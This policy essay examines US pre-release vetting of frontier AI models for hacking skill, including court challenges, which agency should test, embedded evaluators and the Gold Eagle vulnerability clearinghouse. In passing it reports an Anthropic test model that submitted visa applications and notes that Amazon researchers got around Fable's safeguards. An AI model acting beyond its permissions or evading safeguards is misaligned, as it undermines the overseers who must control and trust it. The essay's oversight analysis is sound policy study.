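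Model weights are numbers that nobody can read as a message, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they count as speech. He still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime, which seems wise because the regime would then hold up whether or not weights count as speech.

A developer also makes choices about what its model will say. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court said that the protection of editorial judgement covers social media companies' decisions about which posts to show. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because an editor sees a post before removing it, while a developer shapes a model's general behaviour and can't foresee most of its answers.

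Users may have the best free-speech claim. A novelist who writes with Fable is using it to speak, and people have a right to receive information as well as to express it. Courts would still have to decide how much restricting one writing tool burdens those rights when other tools remain available.

If the First Amendment does apply, the result depends on what the government is trying to control. Rules based on the content of speech usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lawfare notes that laws rarely survive this test. Preventing cyberattacks is surely a compelling interest, but the June order seems poorly tailored. It stopped people from using Fable for letters and homework because of a risk in one type of request, and it left GPT-5.5, which has a similar ability, on the market. Requiring a developer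 to obtain permission before publishing would look even harder to justify, because courts presume that such prior restraints are unconstitutional.

The government would argue that it was regulating what a model can do to computers, not the ideas it expresses. Courts apply a more lenient test to rules of that kind. A narrow requirement to block working attack code would probably have a good chance of passing that test, but a demand that a model give politically acceptable answers before its release would have almost no chance. Conner worries that officials could make such a demand in secret. He cites the order against "woke AI" but gives no example of a secret demand.

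### What could a developer challenge in court?

A developer's chances depend on how the government acted.

| Government action | Possible challenge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An export-control letter | The Commerce Department has no power over remote use, or the order violates free speech | Judges defer on security, and the department can lift the order before they rule |
| A request to limit a launch | Officials made an unlawful threat | The developer agreed, and there may be no written order |
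| A refusal to clear an early customer | Officials acted without legal authority or for improper reasons | The criteria are secret, and the customer bears much of the harm |
| The "covered frontier model" label | The NSA applied the wrong standard | The label imposes no duty, so harm is hard to show |

The first row of the table has been the subject of a lawsuit. Legion LegalTech sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms. No court ruled on whether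 the order was legal.

This could easily happen again. A developer loses revenue every day its model is offline, so it has a strong incentive to settle before a judge can decide the dispute. The government has made a similar argument before. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes designs for 3D-printed guns, challenged export controls on its files. In 2021 the government asked the court to dismiss the case because the agency no longer regulated them, according to the Western District of Texas's 2023 ruling in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*. Courts can still hear a case when the government is likely to repeat what it did. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence, which would have helped Anthropic argue that a repeat was likely.

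The Export Control Reform Act also makes it harder for developers to challenge decisions in court, because it exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to sue federal agencies. A developer would have to bring a constitutional claim or show that the department had clearly exceeded its powers, which is harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable.

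A procedural argument might still matter, because the Export Control Reform Act describes an interagency process with public notice for identifying emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed that process and, if not, what authority allowed him to skip it. If he relied on the "interim" power, a court would have to decide whether that power lets the department act first and complete the process later.

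An informal request is the hardest action to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress views they dislike. OpenAI would have had to show both a threat and a motive to suppress views. Either would have been very hard to prove, because OpenAI had publicly presented the preview as a sensible route to a wider launch.

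### Favouritism and retaliation

Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk for more than three months when the June letter arrived, so the letter raised suspicion. *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the institute's Adam Thierer as saying the administration's priority had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic".

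Some of the record supports this. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control and connected it to his decision to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to apply the same control to other models with comparable hacking capabilities. A federal judge in California later found that one of the Pentagon's two designations was unlawful retaliation, although the appeals court in Washington rejected the retaliation claim against the other.

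Other facts do not fit well with retaliation. The complaint came from Amazon, which would lose money if Anthropic suffered. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, and its own testers praised the safeguards. OpenAI, which had supported the draft order in May and had no comparable feud with the government, also had to limit a launch. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic could have avoided the order by voluntarily withdrawing Fable for a time.

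Most likely, officials had a real security concern and hostility to Anthropic made them quicker to use force. Comparative test results would help check this. The House members asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether models that remained on sale had the same ability. If GPT-5.5 had failed the same test in June and stayed on the market, the argument that Anthropic was treated unequally would be much stronger.

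There is less evidence of favouritism in the choice of early customers. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles said in May that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, or delaying one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He presents both as hypothetical, and nobody has documented a similar case.

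However, an excluded company would have trouble proving any favouritism, because officials have published neither the criteria nor the list of recipients. Soon after the order, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status, as Just Security's essay notes. That advice is sensible, but it favours companies that can afford Washington lawyers, even if every official acts in good faith.

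## Who should do the reviewing?

No single body has everything a reviewer of frontier models needs. The NSA has some of the government's best hackers, but it also uses these models and has a professional interest in software flaws that nobody else knows about. CAISI has worked with developers since 2024, but it is tiny and has lost influence since the June order. Private evaluators can see a great deal inside a company, but only what the company allows.

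### How the candidates compare

| Body | Best qualified to test for | Staff and money | Classified work | Main doubt about independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Hacking | Secret | Yes | It uses the models and exploits software flaws | None |
| CAISI | Hacking and biology, with other agencies' help | $10 million a year, no permanent head | Yes, with other agencies | Its officials informally report to the White House | Stopped in 2026 |
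| CISA | Risks to civilian networks | Lost about a third of its staff in a year | Yes | Little, since it has no offensive role | No model tests so far |
| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | 17 laboratories | Yes, at some | They depend on a department that is expanding its own use of AI | Limited by classification |
| Federally funded research centres | Varies by centre | 42 centres | Yes, at some | They depend on the agency that sponsors them | Limited by the sponsor |
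| Private evaluators | Deception and other misbehaviour | Small teams, such as METR's six people at Anthropic | Usually not | They need the developer's permission | Yes, after redactions |

CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. Its leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now filling in.

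CISA seems well suited to do the reviewing, but it may lack the capacity. It already issues binding security directives to civilian agencies, and it helped design the classified benchmark. Its job is defence, so it has little reason to keep a flaw secret. But by June it was on its third acting director and had not recently had a Senate-confirmed one, and Horizon reported concern that it could not carry out its existing duties.

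The Energy Department's laboratories were the first places to run frontier models in classified settings. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons and also have deep expertise in chemical and biological weapons. The June order gives the department no role, which makes sense for a scheme that covers only hacking but could quickly look like a mistake. Dean Ball expects AI to cause a similar shock in biology before long, though many people are sceptical. If he is right, the NSA would be a much less obvious reviewer. In mid-2025 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already suggested the Energy Department as one possible home for tests of weapons risks.

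Federally funded research and development centres depend on government money but are run by contractors. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories are centres of this kind. Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that they exist to do research that neither the government nor private companies can do as well alone. Agencies presume that a long relationship with a centre brings them independent advice and staff whom the government would struggle to hire directly. The advice may be less independent than they presume, since a centre that has one main customer for decades has some reason to keep it happy.

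All these bodies need people who understand both AI and a field such as hacking or virology, and such people are scarce. NSPM-11 directed the government's personnel office to create a reserve of vetted outside experts whom agencies could call on. Such a reserve might help more than a new testing office, which would probably recruit from the existing ones.

### The NSA's conflict of interest

The NSA protects classified and military networks and breaks into foreign ones. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also commands US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations online. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in a widely used router. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the fix will protect American companies, but also the foreign ministries that the NSA would like to spy on. The NSA could instead keep the flaw secret and use it to break into those ministries' networks.

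By most accounts, the NSA knew for years about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool to exploit it. The tool leaked in 2017, and within weeks attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and many companies. An interagency process now decides which flaws the government discloses, but the NSA also takes part in that process, and section 3 of the June order doesn't mention flaws that officials find while testing a model.

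The interest in secret flaws could affect several decisions about a model:

- **The threshold.** A lower threshold makes more models "covered" and gives the NSA a reason to ask for more of them. Its deputy director has already said that the agency wants access to all models, as Nextgov/FCW reported.
- **The partners.** If fewer organisations get a model early, fewer flaws that the NSA relies on will be found and fixed.
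- **The findings.** The NSA could use what it learns from a test without telling the developer or anyone else.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 9 October 2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. As a result, the paper argues, nobody outside the process has the expertise and the position to catch the NSA's errors. This slightly overstates the NSA's formal power, because the Treasury and Homeland Security help set the standard. But the Treasury was new to AI policy in 2026 and CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, was short of staff, so the NSA's technical judgement probably has the most influence.

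The main reply is that nobody else could do the job as well as the NSA. Judging whether a model is dangerously good at hacking requires knowing what skilled attackers can already do, and much of that knowledge is secret. A civilian tester might be impressed by a technique that foreign intelligence services have used for years, or overlook one that would let a much weaker country catch up. The NSA also has a strong interest in defence because it is responsible for securing the government's most sensitive networks. And the label it applies imposes no duty on a developer, which limits the damage a biased decision could do.

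This is a good argument for having NSA specialists run the hacking tests, but a weaker one for letting the NSA decide which models count as covered. That decision also depends on how much risk the public should accept and who would bear it. The NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI on evaluations, so its experts can contribute without their director making the final decision.

The choice of agency also depends on what the scheme is for. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described it as an "early look" that would make the government more aware of security risks. An intelligence agency is well suited to that, but less suited to telling thousands of companies what to fix.

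### Why OpenAI wanted a civilian body

Horizon reported in June that OpenAI and others had argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models, and that OpenAI had publicly pushed for CAISI to have a more central role. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

The companies had practical reasons to prefer CAISI. They already had agreements with it, and it had reported flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI then fixed. When CAISI announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said that companies could not test for national security risks alone. She said Microsoft would apply what it learned to its product design, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An agency that classifies its results can't help with product design as easily. Foreign customers may also hesitate to buy a model that an American spy agency has had for a month.

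A less flattering reason may be that a small agency that depends on voluntary cooperation is unlikely to be a harsh examiner. OpenAI's request for a larger budget counts against this explanation, though more money would not give CAISI the power to stop a launch.

CAISI lost the argument over the June order, which gives it only a consulting role, through its parent institute, on the benchmark and the framework. By about a week later, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By then the government had also removed the press release about the May agreements from its website. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

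One of the best reasons to choose a civilian tester is that it can publish its work, and CAISI's silence about its testing removes that reason. Devin Lynch, a former official at the Office of the National Cyber Director, wrote in May that CAISI needed to "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with." Britain's AISI, also a government institute, has published detailed results on a leading model's hacking skill.

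CAISI has also become less independent of the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre, so the change began well before the autumn. In November, two former officials confirmed to the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

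Critics fear officials could now alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope the move will bring CAISI influence and money. Both could happen. Cairncross has said he wants the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, and his office approves the partners who get early access to covered models. A bad test result could embarrass him in either role. The arrangement also depends on who works in the White House. Susie Wiles coordinated the agencies' AI work for eight months but is no longer chief of staff, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that followed.

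The best arrangement would probably have the NSA run the classified hacking tests, the Energy Department's laboratories test for weapons risks, and a civilian body combine the results, decide on the label and publish as much as it safely could. CAISI could be that body only if it had a permanent director, a much larger budget and some protection from White House interference.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

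The October proposal by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, would keep the June order's basic design and make two changes:

1. The Pentagon would designate research centres as outside assessors. They would evaluate models and report to agencies with the necessary security clearances, which would still make the final decision.
2. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

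The proposal names four possible assessors: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already work with the agencies building the benchmark. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. This would make them more independent of the companies they assess than FedRAMP's assessors, whom cloud companies normally pay. The proposal does follow FedRAMP in leaving the final decision to agencies.

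But money from developers was never the main worry about the NSA. The four centres work under contracts with the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of. A centre that repeatedly told the NSA it was wrong might reasonably worry about its next contract. The NSA could also overrule the centre, and because the process is classified, nobody outside would know. The proposal would be stronger if the NSA had to explain any decision to overrule a centre in writing to the congressional intelligence committees.

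An Energy Department laboratory would be further from the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests another option that would also be further away, a new research centre under the Commerce Department. The centre would evaluate models, develop benchmarks and compete with industry for staff, which might solve CAISI's hiring problem. But setting up a laboratory takes much longer than extending a contract with an existing one.

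The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an assessor would add time but calls the delay manageable, because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. It does not estimate the delay, which would depend on what the centres did. If they only checked that the NSA's benchmark was sound, they could do so once for each version of the benchmark without delaying any model. If they tested every model, the delay would depend on when they started.

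In the earlier example, a developer asks on 1 February 2027 whether its model is covered, gets an answer on 15 February and hands the model over on 1 March. If an assessor delays the answer by two weeks, it comes on 1 March and nothing else changes. If the delay is six weeks, the answer comes on 29 March, and the partners get the model four weeks late unless the developer goes ahead without waiting. The first reviews would probably be the slowest, since each centre would have to agree with each developer on how to protect the developer's secrets.

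The June order has no criteria for trusted partners. The proposed criteria would be "function-based", meaning they would depend on what an organisation does. They might cover, for instance, companies that run payment systems or maintain software that hospitals use.

An organisation's function alone would not be enough to justify giving it access. A small water company with one IT employee performs a vital function, but it might be unable to keep the model secure or fix the flaws the model found. Giving the model to the company that makes its control software instead could protect it better. Useful criteria would therefore include how many people depend on an organisation, whether it can fix the flaws it finds, and whether it can control who uses the model.

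Published criteria would help most with favouritism. An organisation that isn't on a developer's customer list could apply, and if officials refused, it could ask which condition it had failed. The criteria would reveal very little to an attacker, so this half of the proposal offers much more benefit relative to its drawbacks than the half about assessors. NIST could start on the criteria without waiting for the Pentagon to designate anyone.

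### Assessors inside the companies

Developers have begun to bring in outside reviewers themselves. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

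OpenAI followed in mid-November by announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Unlike testers under the 30-day scheme, these assessors can look at internal models, and at training and monitoring months before a launch. They can also ask the person who ran an experiment about a surprising result, which an outside tester with only API access can't do.

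Comparing METR to a bank examiner is too generous. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR can only publish its opinion. A company could also end the arrangement or decline to renew it, which gives an assessor that wants to stay a reason to soften its criticism.

The limits on publication also matter more than "narrow" suggests, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed. At OpenAI, timing could matter as much as redaction. If an assessor finds a serious fault two weeks before a launch and agrees to delay publication by a month, customers will learn of it two weeks after they start using the model. An easy improvement would be for the agreements to let assessors send such findings to government agencies confidentially before publication.

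Embedded assessors are a useful addition to government testing but a poor replacement for it. They rarely have the classified knowledge to judge a model's value to a foreign intelligence service, and they don't answer to the public. But they are better placed than the NSA to judge whether a company's safeguards and alignment tests work as claimed.

### What the Super Intelligence Force will do

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. It was to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work*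 (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

So far the Force coordinates policy and doesn't test models. Its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It has three main pieces of work under way:

- Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the safety pledge that AI companies signed at the White House in September.
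- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the Force, is building a system through which companies will warn the government of breaches, jailbreaks and similar incidents.
- The president's council of science and technology advisers will write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

The reporting system could fill a gap, because a test before release can't detect what a model does months later. The Force's leaders have told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but have announced no penalty. Michael is an awkward choice because he oversaw the removal of Anthropic's models from the Pentagon's classified work, and the first incident before the Force involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Companies will report more candidly if they trust that the Pentagon won't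 use their reports against them when it awards contracts. A civilian agency such as CISA would have been a safer recipient.

The risk report has a similar problem. In June the advisory council's co-chair was David Sacks, who had helped stop the May draft of the executive order, and its members included the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Horizon. They know the industry well, but some would lose money if the report led to strict controls. The report's findings will be more persuasive if the council publishes its evidence and includes the views of specialists with no stake in AI companies.

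According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. He knows this model from his time chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a self-regulatory body for stockbrokers. That body can discipline its members because federal law requires most brokers to join, and the commission can overrule it. No law requires AI developers to join a similar body, so a company that disliked a finding could leave.

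## Do the gains from holding a model back outweigh the costs?

Delaying a model's release helps the public only if somebody makes good use of the time. The main claimed benefit is a head start for defenders. Chosen organisations get the model early so they can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good tool. Mayer Brown (2026) interprets the June order as relying on this idea. Gold reported for CNN that some AI companies had already held back models for the same reason.

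The head start has to be long enough for someone to find a flaw, confirm it is real, write a fix, and get it installed on the machines that need it. Frontier models have made finding flaws much faster, but the other steps still depend largely on people.

Early access clearly helps companies that own their code and have staff to repair it. In an early update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic benefits from good news about its own project, but customers can count the patches they receive. Mythos Preview also posed a real danger. It turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship produced two, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*.

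### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Its job is to keep organisations from duplicating scans, confirm the flaws they find, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. The White House announced it on 14 July 2026 as Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA and the Pentagon, and a senior official said Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

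According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Gold Eagle takes in AI-generated vulnerability reports in bulk, checks them and removes duplicates. It then discloses the confirmed flaws through VINCE, the platform that CISA already used to coordinate fixes with software makers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that taking part is voluntary and that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them.

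It is hard to say what Gold Eagle has achieved, because no public count of the flaws it has received or helped to fix seems to have appeared by early December. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) said the programme had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

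Companies also have reasons not to report what they find. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank disclosing its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain threat information, but Wiley Rein advises them to check whether it fully covers Gold Eagle. The law's latest extension expires on 11 December 2026, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026). An official acknowledged at the launch that a lapse would be a fundamental problem for the clearinghouse, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

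A list of confirmed but unfixed flaws would also be extremely valuable to an attacker. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that an intruder got into part of the systems of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in late November. Nothing public connects that breach to Gold Eagle. But SC Media noted in July that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, and a bank could reasonably want an explanation before describing its weaknesses to the Treasury.

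Even if Gold Eagle succeeds, that alone would not justify delaying models. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out that the clearinghouse is separate from the early-access scheme. It can also scan software with models already on the market. A delay adds only the chance for the clearinghouse to use a better model before attackers can.

### The backlog

Flaws are hardest to fix in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software with its own models and keeps a public ledger of the findings. In an early count reported by The Next Web, Anthropic had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws, but maintainers had patched only 97.

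By 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck article, called the numbers damning.

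The figures are bad, but probably not as bad as the review suggests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws listed as reported, or 12%, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic. VulnCheck's figures also suggest that more than half of the unresolved public entries appeared after 8 September, so many maintainers may have had less than eight weeks to respond. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fixed in their own products. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone.

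Much of the backlog is due to a shortage of people to check the findings. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000. By November, outside security firms had checked about 6,400 of the 37,966 possible flaws, leaving roughly 31,600. If we assume a modest two hours per flaw, a figure invented for illustration, checking the rest would take 35 people a year. Finishing in 30 days would take more than 400 people.

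Anthropic responded by letting projects ask for unreviewed reports, and it has sent nearly 5,000 of them. This gets information to maintainers sooner but leaves them to do the checking. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely installed data-transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws and rated six as low severity. They had not yet assessed the other nine. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

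The June order does little about this shortage. It directed OMB to look for grant money to develop AI tools that detect flaws, which would add to the backlog. Paying people to check reports and write fixes would probably help more. Wiley Rein reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", which is sensible when there are more flaws than people can fix.

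Attackers may need only a few of these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it might equally mean that the head start worked and the fixes arrived in time. The count also excludes the thousands of findings that Anthropic hasn't published.

### What can 30 days achieve?

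Whether the gains outweigh the costs depends mostly on who has the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a software maker fixes half of its remaining flaws every 15, 60 or 240 days. The table shows how many it would fix during a 30-day or a 90-day lead.

| Time to fix half the flaws | Fixed in 30 days | Fixed in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, such as a large company with its own security team | 75% | 98% |
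| 60 days, such as a well-staffed open-source project | 29% | 65% |
| 240 days, such as a few volunteers with a long backlog | 8% | 23% |

Anthropic's 12% is about what the slowest group would reach in six or seven weeks. Even tripling the lead leaves most flaws open for that group. A large company gets most of the benefit in the first month, if it can also ship the fixes. Oracle used to release security patches every three months, so a 30-day lead would have included a scheduled release only about a third of the time. Oracle has since moved to monthly releases, according to The Next Web.

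Customers must then install the patch. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. A utility that installs patches every two months could therefore be in more danger just after a patch comes out than before, even if the software maker did everything right.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to apply a 30-day disclosure period to serious flaws starting in January 2027, after which the technical details would become public. The deadline might persuade slow maintainers to hurry. But if they kept working at the speed of the table's slowest group, more than nine in ten flaws would still be unfixed when the details came out, unless Anthropic made exceptions.

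The lead also ends when attackers can use another model that is just as good. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos about a month after Anthropic announced it. If a competitor is 30 days behind and releases its model immediately, holding the first model back for 90 days gives defenders a lead of only about 30 days. Defenders would get the full 90 days only if the competitor held its model back too.

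If a competitor is a month behind, the June order's 30-day government window could use up the lead before any software company starts fixing flaws. Officials could avoid this by keeping the window short or by reporting flaws to software makers as they find them.

Open models limit how long holding a model back can help, and no agreement among American companies can extend that time. Research cited earlier found that freely available models could already detect many of the flaws used to showcase Mythos, although turning a flaw into a working attack is harder. VulnCheck found another sign that flaws don't stay secret: the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in under two months. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding sat, the more likely someone else was to find and fix it first. Some duplicates may have more ordinary causes, but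 attackers can also find flaws independently.

Delaying a closed model's release is most useful when its safeguards are weak or untested. Safeguards that block most attackers can protect the public for some time after release, which makes a 30-day delay less necessary. But if attackers get around them quickly, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable, the time spent patching beforehand matters much more.

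### Who bears the costs?

Organisations outside the chosen group have to wait for access. Only about 50 had Mythos in its first weeks, and many others could have used it to scan software they had written themselves. But most organisations run software that someone else made, so they usually gain more when the supplier has the model than when they have it themselves.

The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, thinks shared findings could "level the playing field" for such organisations, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its programmes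 for defenders into three access tiers in October to reach more of them. Many defenders had to wait. The number of attacks they suffered as a result is unknown and may well be impossible to measure.

The developer loses sales when it holds a model back. If each model would be its best product for 120 days and every release is delayed by 30 days, each model still gets its full 120 days before a successor replaces it. The developer is always a month behind where it would have been, which is costly for a fast-growing company but much less costly than losing a quarter of its income. The loss is larger if competitors don't wait and win its customers. Trusted partners may pay for early use, which would offset some of the loss, and the company can do its own final tests during the delay. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published what its delays in 2026 cost, so any dollar figure would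 be a guess.

Smaller developers may find a classified process particularly hard. They would need staff with security clearances, or lawyers who could deal with several agencies, and the cost would be about the same for a company with one product as for OpenAI. But the scheme covers only models with exceptional hacking skills, and few small companies have trained one. That could change, because a small team can take a strong open model and train it further for security work. The economic reasoning is sound, but the harm is still a prediction. The framework dates only from August, and no small developer has publicly blamed it for a lost launch.

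Customers might turn to Chinese or open models, as five senators warned after the Anthropic suspension. But withdrawing a model that businesses already depend on is much more disruptive than delaying one they have never used. During a 30-day delay, customers would still have the previous American model, so a Chinese model would have to beat that one to win them over. If Chinese developers were six months behind, the delay would cut the American lead to five months. If they were two weeks behind, they would be ahead by the launch, and the senators would have much more reason to worry. Frequent or unpredictable delays could also drive customers away, even if each was short.

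Chosen partners can also gain a commercial advantage. Anthropic's Glasswing update reports, as a success, that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer. The transfer didn't involve a flaw in widely used software, so rival banks without Mythos got no benefit. A security company with early access can also improve its products before its competitors can. Developers could reduce this advantage by limiting early use to finding and fixing flaws, and by requiring partners to share any findings that affect others. Even with these limits, a partner's staff will learn how to work with the model before competitors' staff can.

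### The arguments against vetting

In May, when the White House was reportedly considering a formal approval process for new models, two think tanks made the best-developed arguments against reviewing models before release. Both were arguing against a mandatory system, so some of their objections apply less to the voluntary scheme that Trump signed in June.

Lyons (2026) rejected the comparison between AI vetting and drug approval in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that a drug's chemistry is fixed and testers can measure its risks, while a language model can respond to a nearly infinite range of requests. Developers with full access to their own models still can't predict or eliminate false answers, he wrote, so a government certificate would give "at most a false sense of security".

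This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe in general. It is a weaker argument against testing hacking skill, because testers can see whether a model has broken into a target. They may still miss something, but if a model does break in, officials can warn software makers without having to predict everything else it might do.

Lyons also argued that compliance costs would protect established companies from start-ups, and noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. He preferred to rely on the companies' own caution, backed by lawsuits when their products cause harm. His main example was Glasswing, because Anthropic found the danger and restricted Mythos without a government order.

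The example does show that a company can hold back a valuable product voluntarily, in which case a mandatory delay would have added little. It doesn't show that every developer would do the same, especially one that was losing to a competitor. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to this kind of harm. A hospital attacked by criminals may never learn which model they used, and a payment years later would not undo the attack. Lyons's belief that liability will produce good industry standards is a prediction, as is the opposing belief that reviewers would do better.

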